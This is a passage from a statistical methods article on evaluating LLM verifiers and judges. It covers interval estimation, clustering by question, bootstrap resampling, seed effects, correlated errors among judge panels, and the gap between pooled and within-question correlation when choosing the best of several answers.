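In the bank after demotion, d is 2.8 for each of the 15 trusted correct answers, −6.2 for each of the six trusted wrong ones, and −8.3 for the correct answer that Haiku rejected. For the other 278 answers it is only 0.01. Practically all the uncertainty therefore comes from 22 answers. The standard error is 0.069, and adding and subtracting 1.96 times that gives an interval from 0.67 to 0.94, more than three times as wide as Fisher's. (It is still rough, because the formula works best with many answers of each kind.)

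The same formula shows how many answers a researcher would need for an interval of ±0.1:

| Case | Correlation | Answers needed, by Fisher's method | Answers needed, by the formula above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the answers correct, s = 0.9, f = 0.2 | 0.70 | 100 | 190 |
| 5% correct, s = 0.9, f = 0.2 | 0.36 | 290 | 400 |
| Haiku's bank, after demotion by retrieval | 0.81 | 50 | 540 |

Fisher's interval can also be too wide. For the full GPT-5.4 model's correlation of 0.29, it runs from 0.18 to 0.39. It should run from 0.22 to 0.36 if the model was lenient and accepted all 16 correct answers and 104 wrong ones, but from 0.07 to 0.51 if the model was strict and accepted five correct answers and ten wrong ones. A reader can't tell how precise the 0.29 is without knowing how many answers the model accepted.

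A bank is easier to plan by starting from the number of correct answers. To estimate a sensitivity of about 0.8 to within ±0.1, a researcher needs about 60 correct answers. At Haiku's base rate of 5.3%, finding that many means labelling about 1,150 answers.

Small counts also limit what we can conclude when we observe no errors. Retrieval demoted none of the 15 correct answers that Haiku trusted, but if it wrongly demoted 18% of such answers, it would still demote none of the 15 about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The result is therefore compatible with a demotion rate of up to 18%. At that rate, retrieval would demote about three of the 15, and the correlation would be about 0.69. Asadolahi and colleagues describe the zero as a low-count estimate.

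*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation for problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts. It concludes only that the model's chance of success on such a problem is probably no higher than 2.3%.

### Many answers to the same question

A large bank of answers can contain much less information than its size suggests if it has many answers to each question. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UNISCALE*, present a system that decides which model should answer a question and how much computation to use. They checked the verifier that guides its search by comparing the verifier's scores with correctness on 105,840 samples, and found a correlation of 0.506. Correct answers scored 0.88 on average and wrong ones 0.60.

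Those samples came from only 210 questions. Each question has 504 samples, three from each of 168 configurations. If the verifier misjudges the method a question requires, it may repeat that mistake on hundreds of the question's samples.

Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, the number of unrelated answers that would give the same precision:

**effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

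Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ measures how similar the values of d are for two answers to the same question. If ρ is 0, these values are no more similar than those for answers to different questions, and if ρ is 1, answers after the first add no information.

Huang and colleagues give neither ρ nor an interval, so the table shows what several assumptions would imply.

| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | 95% interval for the correlation |
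|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105,840 | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 4,050 | 0.48 to 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 1,040 | 0.46 to 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 420 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 1 | 210 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

The correlation is clearly above zero in every row, so the published significance level (P < 0.001) isn't in doubt. But if ρ is 0.2, another verifier with a correlation of, for example, 0.48 could be either better or worse than this one.

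Sampling more answers to the same questions would hardly help. With ρ at 0.2, even an unlimited number of answers to 210 questions would give only as much information as 1,050 independent answers. Five answers per question would already give as much as about 580, so most of the budget would be better used on new questions.

Researchers who measure the accuracy of language models have the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which treat related questions or answers as a group. *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements such methods, cites Miller for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing in which the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines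 were 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true standard errors roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

The standard error for a correlation needs only a small change to allow for clustering. We sum the values of d within each question, square each total, and then add the squares.

### Resampling whole questions

The bootstrap gives an interval without any of these formulas. It treats the bank as a stand-in for the population of questions and draws new banks from it:

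1. From a bank with K questions, draw K questions at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Take every answer to each question drawn, and include them again if the question comes up again.
3. Compute the correlation over these answers.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times or more, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

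Resampling individual answers is a mistake when each question has several, because it treats answers to the same question as unrelated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses several paraphrases of each question, so it resamples whole questions.

The bootstrap has trouble with rare events too. In a bank of 100 questions with five correct answers, about 0.6% of the resampled banks contain no correct answer, which leaves the correlation undefined. The bootstrap also can't produce a kind of mistake that the original bank doesn't contain. Retrieval never demoted a correct answer in the original bank, so it never does in a resampled one. The interval therefore leaves out that risk, and the 18% limit should be reported beside it.

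A paired bootstrap compares two verifiers by computing both correlations on the same draw of questions and recording the difference. If a draw contains many hard questions, both correlations are likely to fall, so the difference changes less than either correlation.

Suppose two verifiers have correlations of 0.29 and 0.18, each with a standard error of 0.06. If their sampling errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 0.085, and a gap of 0.11 could easily be chance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference is 0.046, and the gap is more than twice that. Separate intervals for the two verifiers don't account for the correlation between their errors, so an interval for the difference has to come from the paired calculation.

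Fiedler used a paired bootstrap for a different comparison, testing whether one judge, Mistral Large, did equally well on two models' answers. On the biology questions, the gap between the judge's sensitivity and its false acceptance rate was 0.29 smaller for Gemma's answers than for Qwen's, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.46. On mathematics it was 0.12 smaller, but the interval ran from −0.02 to 0.25, so the judge may have been equally good on both models' answers.

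### Which of the six verifiers differ

Asadolahi and colleagues give neither intervals nor separate values for each seed in their table of verifier correlations. For the demotion experiment, they give bootstrap results from 2,000 resampled banks but don't state whether they resampled answers or questions.

| What flagged the answers to demote | Resampled banks in which demotion raised the correlation |
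|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, full model | 94% |
| Resampling Haiku | 84% |
| Panel, mean score | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68% |
| Adversarial judge | 67% |
| Panel, majority vote | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3% |

The usual standard requires a benefit in at least 97.5% of the resampled banks, and only retrieval meets it. The full GPT-5.4 model may well have helped, since its benefit appeared in 94% of the banks, but at least one of eight useless candidates would reach 94% by luck about 39% of the time, assuming their results were unrelated. Nano made the scores worse in 97% of the banks, so it probably does harm.

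These percentages compare each verifier with doing nothing, so they don't establish which of two verifiers is better. Retrieval's lead over the full GPT-5.4 model is unlikely to be due to chance, however. Its correlation was 0.47 higher. Assuming 300 separate questions, that difference is more than three standard errors even if both verifiers accepted few answers, which is when correlations are least precise.

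The correlations for GPT-5.4 mini (0.18), the adversarial judge (0.22) and the full model (0.29) are too close to rank. The rise from nano at −0.04 to the full model at 0.29 is probably real, since nano's demotions almost always did harm and the full model's usually helped. But three models with uncertain correlations are weak evidence that truth tracking improves steadily with size.

### What a seed changes

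A seed fixes the random choices in a run. Depending on the experiment, it may determine the sampled answers, the order of the questions, the selection of questions from a larger set, or the course of training. In the database experiment by Asadolahi and colleagues, each seed set the order of the questions. An agent without memory got 52.4% of the questions right under both seeds because the order made no difference to it, so the second run gave no new information about that agent.

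The researchers don't say whether the three seeds in the bank of 300 used the same 100 questions. If they did, the bank has 100 questions with three answers each. With ρ at 0.5, its effective size would be 150, and standard errors calculated from 300 separate answers would be about 30% too small.

Results can depend heavily on the training seed. Xu and colleagues studied models that train on their own answers, and counted how many problems a model lost for every problem it gained. For one method, this ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across seeds, so a single run could have suggested either a net gain or a net loss.

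Results can also vary when the model always chooses the most likely token. When Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model this way twice on 200 problems, 7.5% of its answers changed between right and wrong. The main cause was the way the server processes several requests together. In a direct test, sending the requests one at a time reduced the changes from 16 to four. This is another reason to run every verifier on the same stored answers.

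### What three seeds can show

Three seeds give an average and a rough spread, but the 95% interval for the average is wide because three values give a poor estimate of how much the correlation varies between seeds. The interval extends 2.5 standard deviations to each side, compared with 1.2 for five seeds and 0.7 for ten. If three seeds gave correlations of 0.15, 0.22 and 0.29, the interval would run from 0.05 to 0.39.

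Agreement among three seeds is also weak evidence that one verifier is better than another, because if two verifiers were equally good, one of them would still come out ahead in all three seeds a quarter of the time. Three seeds are enough to show that a result is very unstable, or to support a difference as large as retrieval's, but not to rank verifiers that perform similarly.

Extra seeds can't make up for too few questions, or extra questions for too few seeds. If the aim is to learn how a verifier does on a stored bank of answers from a fixed agent, adding questions usually helps more than adding seeds. If each seed trains a new model or fills a memory from scratch, the runs themselves vary, and thousands of answers from one run describe only that run.

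### Pooling the seeds or averaging them

Asadolahi and colleagues pooled their three seeds into one bank and computed a single correlation. Computing a correlation for each seed and averaging the three could give a different result, because the pooled correlation also reflects differences between the seeds.

For an extreme example, suppose a bank combines two runs of 100 answers:

| | Correct answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correlation |
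|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 20 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 0 |
| Run B | 80 | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 0 |
| Pooled | 100 | 68 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 0.36 |

The verifier doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones within either run, but it accepts more answers in the run where more are correct. Runs that differ only in random choices should rarely differ this much. The effect is more likely when someone pools banks from different models or topics.

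Averaging the seeds' correlations avoids this effect, but each correlation is computed from fewer correct answers. With about five correct answers per seed, one answer can change a seed's correlation by 0.12, and a seed with no correct answers has no correlation to average. For a bank like Haiku's, it makes sense to report the pooled correlation as the main result and list each seed's correlation separately, with its number of correct answers. If the pooled correlation is higher than every seed's correlation, differences between the seeds are probably inflating it.

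### The leave-one-seed-out test

Asadolahi and colleagues chose a verifier on two seeds and tested it on the third. Retrieval won all three rounds, and its benefit averaged 0.45 more than that of the verifiers that failed their criterion.

Retrieval's success is unlikely to be luck. If six verifiers were equally good, the same one would come first in three unrelated seeds only about one time in 36. The size of the benefit is less certain, because each held-out seed had only about five correct answers.

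Any two of the three rounds share a seed in the data used for selection, so the rounds are weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be. If the seeds shared their questions, the researchers also tested the verifier on new answers to the same questions they had used to choose it. A verifier whose documents happened to cover those questions would then do well in every round.

A stricter test would hold out some questions when choosing the verifier. The researchers could divide the questions, each with all its answers, into five groups, choose a verifier on four of them, and measure its benefit on the fifth. Testing that verifier with another answering model or topic would show whether the choice carries over to different kinds of answers.

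### Evidence from experiments on people

Psychologists have studied how repeatable these measures are with far more data than most verifier studies collect. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures, including phi, of how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, using data from six existing experiments in which people made simple visual decisions and rated their confidence.

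To test precision, Rahnev deliberately spoiled a small share of the ratings, lowering confidence by one point after correct decisions and raising it by one point after wrong ones. A good measure should fall by more than it normally varies between sets of trials. With 2% of the ratings spoiled, the average drop across all the measures was:

| Trials in each set | Drop, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
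| 50 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 1.04 |

Precision rose roughly with the square root of the number of trials, as sampling theory predicts. Even with 400 trials, the drop was only about as large as the ordinary variation. Phi was slightly more precise than average, but only one of the 17 measures, meta-uncertainty, was clearly worse than the rest, so switching from phi to another measure is unlikely to make up for a small bank.

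Rahnev then checked whether the measures ranked people consistently. Split-half reliability, which compares scores from a person's odd-numbered and even-numbered trials, averaged 0.42 with 50 trials, 0.86 with 100 and 0.97 with 400. Test–retest reliability, which compares scores from different days, was much lower. Even with 400 trials, no measure exceeded 0.75, and only the five that don't correct for task performance, including phi, reached 0.5.

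Those five may be stable partly because people's performance on the task was stable. All five rose strongly when the task became easier. Phi had the smallest effect size, 1.34 standard deviations between the hardest and easiest conditions, which is still large by the usual conventions. Phi was also the most sensitive of the five to a general shift towards higher confidence, with an effect size of 0.81.

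The gap between split-half and test–retest reliability also matters when testing a verifier. Splitting one question bank in half measures the noise within that bank, but the result may change much more with a new set of questions or after an update to the model. The test–retest figures come from only one experiment with 70 people, so Rahnev asks for a replication before anyone relies on them.

Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person, and 400 for studies that compare people. These numbers don't apply directly to verifiers, because the tasks offered two choices and Rahnev excluded people who were right less than 60% or more than 95% of the time. A bank like Haiku's, where 5.3% of the answers are correct, is far outside that range and needs many more answers.

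### What to report

- the number of questions, answers and correct answers, in total and for each seed
- the number of correct and wrong answers that each yes/no verifier accepted
- each correlation with its 95% interval, the method behind the interval, and whether the resampling used answers or whole questions
- the number of resampled banks in which the correlation was undefined
- for any claim that one verifier is better, the difference between them and its interval from a paired bootstrap
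- what the seed changed, and whether the seeds used the same questions
- the correlation for each seed beside the pooled value
- for any mistake that never occurred, the number of chances it had to occur and the highest rate compatible with the result
- how many verifiers and prompts the researchers tried, including those they dropped
- the stored answers, scores and labels, so that others can recompute the intervals

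## Checking whether the verifier repeats the self-grader's errors

A verifier can track the truth fairly well and still help little if it accepts the same wrong answers as the self-grader. Suppose three verifiers score Haiku's bank of 300 answers. Each accepts 50 wrong answers and the 15 correct answers that Haiku trusted, so all three have a Corr(V, U) of 0.42. They differ only in which wrong answers they accept.

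| Wrong answers accepted that Haiku also trusted | Corr(E, B) | Truth tracking of the stored scores after demotion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 23 of 50 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 0 of 50 | −0.35 | 0.97 |

The stored scores start at 0.22, so demoting trusted answers that a verifier rejects improves the scores in all three cases, but by very different amounts.

The middle column compares the self-grade bias, B = G − U, with the verifier error, E = V − U. For yes/no scores, each error is 1 when the grader accepts a wrong answer, −1 when it rejects a correct one, and 0 when it judges the answer correctly. Corr(E, B) is meant to show whether the verifier and the self-grader go wrong on the same answers.

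Asadolahi and colleagues require a high Corr(V, U) and a Corr(E, B) close to zero, and call these two conditions the Error-Independence Assumption. They ignore the sign of Corr(E, B), which is hard to justify for this use. The third verifier in the table has a correlation well away from zero, but it is the best of the three because it never accepts a wrong answer that Haiku accepted.

### The published values

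For the verifiers that judged Haiku's answers, Asadolahi and colleagues report:

| Verifier | Corr(E, B) |
|---|---|
| Resampling Haiku | −0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4, full model | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.32 |
| Adversarial judge (Haiku) | 0.36 |
| Panel of the three GPT-5.4 models, mean score | 0.33 |
| Best possible panel of the same three | 0.30 |

Resampling and nano meet this condition but barely track the truth. The full GPT-5.4 model and mini track it better than nano, but their errors are more like Haiku's. Only retrieval both meets the condition and tracks the truth well.

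The researchers' explanation is that a self-grade comes from what the model believes, and another language model has learned many of the same beliefs from similar text. A wrong answer that seems right to Haiku will therefore often seem right to GPT-5.4. A verifier that reads something else, such as a document or a program's output, has no particular reason to go wrong on the same answers, but it still might, for example if the document repeats a popular misconception that both models learned.

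Broader evidence suggests that similar models approve each other's mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine kinds of task. They defined a verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of models from other families. For 12 of the models, they also measured how similar the written solutions were. The more a verifier's solutions resembled the solver's, the more of the solver's wrong answers it accepted.

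Similarity may not be the whole cause. Two strong models probably write similar solutions, and a strong solver's few mistakes tend to be on hard problems, where any verifier would struggle. Still, we would expect this result if shared beliefs were the problem. Lu and colleagues also found smaller gains on factual questions than on mathematics and logic puzzles, since checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. All the questions in Haiku's bank are factual.

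### Why averaging several judges doesn't help much

Averaging scores from several models reduces error less when the models' errors are correlated. In Haiku's bank, the errors of the two strongest judges had a correlation of 0.69. If both judges' errors have the same variance, averaging their scores cuts that variance by only about 15%, compared with 50% if the errors were uncorrelated.

Averaging can even make Corr(E, B) worse. Suppose k judges have errors with the same standard deviation, a correlation of ρ with one another, and a correlation of c with B. The average error has the same covariance with B as each judge's error, but a smaller standard deviation, so

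**Corr(average E, B) = c / √[(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k]**

which is at least as large as c whenever c is positive. Averaging cancels the mistakes that the judges make separately and leaves those they have in common, and some of these are also Haiku's. This fits the published values: the three GPT-5.4 models have an average Corr(E, B) of 0.25, and their panel has 0.33.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap in a larger panel. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences from a benchmark called MNLI. They had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli recorded each judge's verdict on each item as right or wrong, and found an average correlation of 0.391 between two judges' errors.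 The effective number of votes uses the same formula as the effective sample size for several answers to one question:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

If the correlation stayed at 0.391, no number of extra judges could raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli also simulated nine judges with the same strengths and weaknesses but unrelated errors, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of 1,000 sentence problems, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but a user without labels couldn't identify the best judge. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates from how they disagreed, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation.

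Some of the overlap could come from items that are hard for everybody. To test this, Kohli divided the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. The average correlation fell to 0.060, so this kind of difficulty explains little of the 0.391. But people's disagreement is an imperfect guide to what is hard for a model, and the majority label on an ambiguous sentence may not be correct. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, which is better but still far from nine.

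Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies.

Newer models show the same pattern more strongly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models pick the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. The errors of five much weaker open models had a correlation of only 0.20. Adjusting for how hard the pairs were for the open models barely changed the correlation among the three leading models.

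The effective number of votes does not measure accuracy. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with the five open ones and got 3.83 effective votes, but this mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Voting can also help when the effective number is small. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, used 21 judges with an error correlation of 0.36, or about 2.6 effective votes, and the panel still outperformed every one of its members.

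A low average correlation across all pairs of judges can also mislead, because it can hide a small group that fails together. In one artificial test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on up to 20% of their response pairs, choosing pairs where judges biased towards one position had backed the same response. The panel's measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which implies more independent votes, but only 79% of its well-supported decisions were now right.

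### One verifier, many answers

A single verifier's errors can also be related across the answers it scores. This matters in a common training method, in which a model writes several answers to one problem and learns from those that score above the group's average. If the scoring errors are unrelated, they partly cancel in that average.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied 24,998 groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, gave to mathematics problems. Simple rules scored each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, so they are not verifiers in the sense used here. However, they can score an answer incorrectly when it is written in an unexpected form. The errors within a group had a correlation of 0.530 (95% interval 0.500 to 0.560), so eight answers carried about as much information about the scoring errors as 1.70 answers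 with independent errors.

The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A rule that can't parse one way of writing a square root will reject that notation in all eight answers. More verifiers of the same kind wouldn't change this.

Xin acknowledges a weakness in the figure. Easy problems produce groups with few errors and hard problems produce groups with many, so the errors in a group would be correlated over the whole dataset even if they were independent for any given problem. Xin also computed the correlation from the rules' verdicts alone, without the human labels collected for another part of the study, so it is hard to tell how many of the "errors" were the verifier's and how many were wrong answers by the model.

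### Correctness is part of both errors

Corr(E, B) has a similar problem, which comes from its definition. Since E = V − U and B = G − U, multiplying out the covariance gives

**Cov(E, B) = Cov(V, G) − Cov(V, U) − Cov(G, U) + Var(U)**

Only the first term compares the verifier with the self-grader. The last term is positive whenever a bank contains both right and wrong answers, because the same U is subtracted from both scores.

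In the six-question quiz, the self-grader accepted every answer, so B is 1 for the three wrong answers and 0 for the three right ones. The verifier accepted one wrong answer and rejected one right one. Because the self-grades were all the same, Cov(V, G) is zero. Corr(E, B) is still 0.58, all of it from U, and could be mistaken for a serious overlap.

In Haiku's bank, Var(U) is 0.0505 and Cov(G, U) is 0.0244. If a verifier gives every answer the same score, its scores don't covary with anything, so its Cov(E, B) is 0.0505 − 0.0244 = 0.0261. Dividing by the standard deviations of E (0.225) and B (0.501) gives a correlation of 0.23. A verifier that scores by coin toss has the same expected covariance, but its errors vary more, so its correlation is about 0.095. Nano's published value is 0.11, so its errors may be no more related to Haiku's than those of a coin toss.

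The size of this effect depends on the base rate. If half the answers were correct and Haiku accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, a coin toss would have a Corr(E, B) of 0.39, which is higher than any value in the study.

Asadolahi and colleagues call their two conditions independent in the sense that a verifier can meet one and fail the other, as resampling shows. The quantities are still arithmetically related, because Cov(V, U) appears with a minus sign in the formula for Cov(E, B). If a verifier tracks the truth better while Cov(V, G) stays the same, Cov(E, B) falls automatically. Retrieval's Cov(E, B) is therefore low partly because its truth tracking is high, which Cov(V, U) already measures.

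Splitting the covariance by correctness separates the two effects. Let D be the average score of the correct answers minus the average score of the wrong ones, which for a yes/no grader is s − f. Then

**Cov(E, B) = shared part + Var(U) × (1 − D for V) × (1 − D for G)**

The shared part is the average of two covariances of V and G, one among the wrong answers and one among the correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Asadolahi and colleagues call the other term the "truth-induced component". They note that it remains even when a verifier's errors are unrelated to the self-grader's among answers of the same correctness, but they don't subtract it from their results.

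Part of their finding remains after the subtraction. The formula implies that Corr(E, B) in this bank can't exceed 0.23, the value for a constant score, if the verifier has no shared part. The full GPT-5.4 model, mini and the adversarial judge all exceed that limit, at 0.31 to 0.36. The limit is lower for a verifier whose scores vary. For the full model, it would be 0.04 in the lenient case considered earlier and 0.14 in the strict one. Sampling error could explain some of the difference, but these three judges probably did repeat a fair number of Haiku's mistakes.

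### Is the condition necessary?

Asadolahi and colleagues also claim to prove that a verifier must meet their criterion to correct inflated scores. The proof concerns a correction that moves each stored score part of the way towards the verifier's score. With a step of α between 0 and 1, the new score is G − α(G − V). The argument runs as follows:

1. Subtracting U from the new score gives the new bias, B′ = (1 − α)B + αE.
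2. Let β be the slope of the regression of E on B, which is Cov(E, B)/Var(B). Then E = βB + η, where η is the part of the verifier's error that is uncorrelated with B.
3. Substituting this into B′ and taking the variance gives

**Var(B′) = (1 − α(1 − β))² × Var(B) + α² × Var(η)**

If β is 1 or more, the first term is at least Var(B) for every step, so the correction can't reduce the variance. If β is below 1, a small enough step always reduces the variance, because the first term falls in proportion to α while the second grows only with α².

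The algebra is right, but a slope of 1 is extreme. The slope equals Corr(E, B) × SD(E)/SD(B). In Haiku's bank, SD(B) is 0.50, and SD(E) cannot exceed about 0.60 for any verifier with scores from 0 to 1. For every step to do harm, Corr(E, B) would therefore have to be at least 0.84, and the highest published value is 0.36. By this formula, a suitable step could have reduced the variance of B for every verifier in the study, including nano, whose demotions made the stored scores worse.

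The formula can also give a large reduction in variance for a correction that does nothing useful. Suppose the verifier gives every answer a score of 0.5 and the step is 0.9. Haiku's grades of 1 and 0 become 0.55 and 0.45. The variance of B falls from 0.251 to 0.048 because the stored scores now vary less. This 81% reduction is almost the largest the formula can give for a constant score. But the correction only rescales the grades, so the same 144 answers still have the higher score, right and wrong answers that shared a score still share one, and Corr(G, U) stays at 0.22.

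Random demotion is an example of this with real counts. In the rebuilt table, it cuts the variance of B from 0.251 to about 0.110, but truth tracking falls to 0.06.

If the aim is to raise the correlation between the stored scores and correctness, the requirement is different. Differentiating Corr(G + tV, U) at t = 0 shows that adding a little of the verifier's score helps when

**Corr(V, U) > Corr(V, G) × Corr(G, U)**

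provided that Corr(G, U) is positive, as it is here. A verifier that simply copies the self-grade has equal values on both sides, so it adds nothing. A verifier that tracks the truth better than the self-grade always helps, however many of its mistakes are the same, because Corr(V, G) can't exceed 1. The full GPT-5.4 model is an example. Its 0.29 is above Haiku's 0.22, and its demotions raised the stored scores to 0.32 even though its Corr(E, B) was 0.31.

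An improvement therefore doesn't require a low Corr(E, B). It is still reasonable to prefer a verifier whose mistakes differ from the self-grader's, because the three imaginary verifiers at the start of this section tracked the truth equally well but had very different effects.

### A cleaner check

Computing the correlation separately for wrong and correct answers removes the problem with U. Among the wrong answers, U is always 0, so E is the verifier's score and B is the self-grade. Their correlation shows whether the verifier tends to accept the wrong answers that the self-grader accepted. If the verifier scores by coin toss, the expected correlation is zero at any base rate. If it gives every answer the same score, the correlation is undefined, which is the right result for a verifier that makes no distinctions.

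For the three imaginary verifiers, the correlations among the 284 wrong answers are 0.51, 0.01 and −0.42. With yes/no verdicts, the two acceptance rates behind each correlation are easier to interpret than the correlation itself. The first verifier accepts 39% of the wrong answers that Haiku accepted and none of those that Haiku rejected.

The published figures allow a rough version of this check for two of the real verifiers, if we assume that they gave yes/no verdicts:

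| Verifier | Accepted, of the 129 wrong answers that Haiku trusted | Accepted, of the 155 wrong answers that Haiku rejected | Correlation among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 6 | about 5 | 0.04 |
| Resampling | 52 | 82 or 83 | −0.13 |

The counts for trusted answers come from the demotion experiment. The counts for rejected answers are the ones that best reproduce each verifier's published Corr(V, U) and Corr(E, B). Both correlations match to two decimals for resampling, but for retrieval Corr(V, U) is 0.75 instead of the published 0.76.

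Retrieval's few mistakes seem unrelated to Haiku's. Resampling apparently accepted 40% of the wrong answers that Haiku trusted and 53% of those that Haiku rejected, so resampling's mistakes differ from Haiku's more than you would expect from the published −0.03. This may be because Haiku sometimes gives the same answer in every sample and still grades it as wrong.

The same calculation on the correct answers would show whether both graders reject the same good ones. Haiku rejected only one of its 16 correct answers, which is too few to compare, so a researcher who cares about that kind of mistake needs a bank with more correct answers. A correlation among the wrong answers also doesn't show why two graders agree. The two models may share a blind spot, but some wrong answers are plausible enough to fool almost any grader. Comparing answers of similar difficulty, as Kohli did with sentence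 pairs, can help to separate these two causes.

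## Using the verifier to choose answers, and measuring again afterwards

A verifier's scores can correlate strongly with correctness and still be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. Suppose a model gets the easy half of a question bank right 90% of the time and the hard half right 10% of the time. The verifier bases its scores only on the question's difficulty, giving every answer 0.9 on easy questions and 0.1 on hard ones. Correct answers then score 0.82 on average and wrong ones 0.18, and the correlation is 0.8.

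When the model writes four answers to each question and the system keeps the one with the highest score, the choice is random because all four scores tie. The system is therefore right 50% of the time, the same as with a single answer. A perfect verifier would raise this to 67%.

The same verifier would also help decide which questions to answer. A system that passed the hard questions to a person would answer about 90% of the rest correctly.

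### Correlation within a question

These two uses depend on different parts of the covariance. If every question has the same number of answers,

**Cov(V, U) = covariance of the questions' averages + average covariance within a question**

In the example, a question's average score and its share of correct answers are either both 0.4 above 0.5 or both 0.4 below it, so the first term is 0.16. The second term is zero because V never varies within a question. Dividing 0.16 by the product of the standard deviations of V and U, which are 0.4 and 0.5, gives 0.8.

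The within-question correlation leaves out the first term. It is the correlation between V and U after subtracting each question's average score from the V of each of its answers, and its share of correct answers from each U. In the example, this makes every V zero, so the correlation is undefined. With a little random variation in the scores, it would be about zero.

When a question's answers are all right or all wrong, no verifier can improve the choice, but any variation in their scores pulls the within-question correlation towards zero. The correlation is worth reporting both with and without these questions.

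The pooled correlation, computed over all the answers at once, combines the two parts:

**pooled r = r between × √(b_V × b_U) + r within × √((1 − b_V) × (1 − b_U))**

Here b_V and b_U are the shares of the variance of V and U that lie between questions. If most of the variance is between questions, we can learn very little from the pooled correlation about how well the verifier chooses answers.

### Choosing among four responses

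Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' replies. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100. The reference was a quality score between 0 and 1 from an earlier dataset, so it is a stand-in for quality and not a label of right or wrong.

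The pooled correlation was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. Choosing the highest-scoring response achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that always choosing the best response would bring. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

Most of the variance came from differences between prompts, 74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the reference. By the formula above, the within-prompt part contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, of the pooled 0.47. The rest comes from agreement about which prompts tend to get good responses.

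Ties made it even harder to choose a response. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied, and on 99% of prompts at least two responses shared the top score.

Landesberg then added a deliberately bad response to each prompt. The pooled correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain rose to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four responses.

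Five other judges scored responses to a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation was lower than the pooled correlation for every judge, but here the two ranked the judges by gain equally well. A high pooled value is therefore still of some use, but it makes a judge look better at choosing answers than it is.

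The gap between the pooled and within-problem correlations was smaller on mathematics problems with right/wrong labels. On 512 problems with 32 answers each, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.30, and the judge captured 30% of the possible gain. Only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems, so recognising easy problems could not raise the pooled correlation as much.

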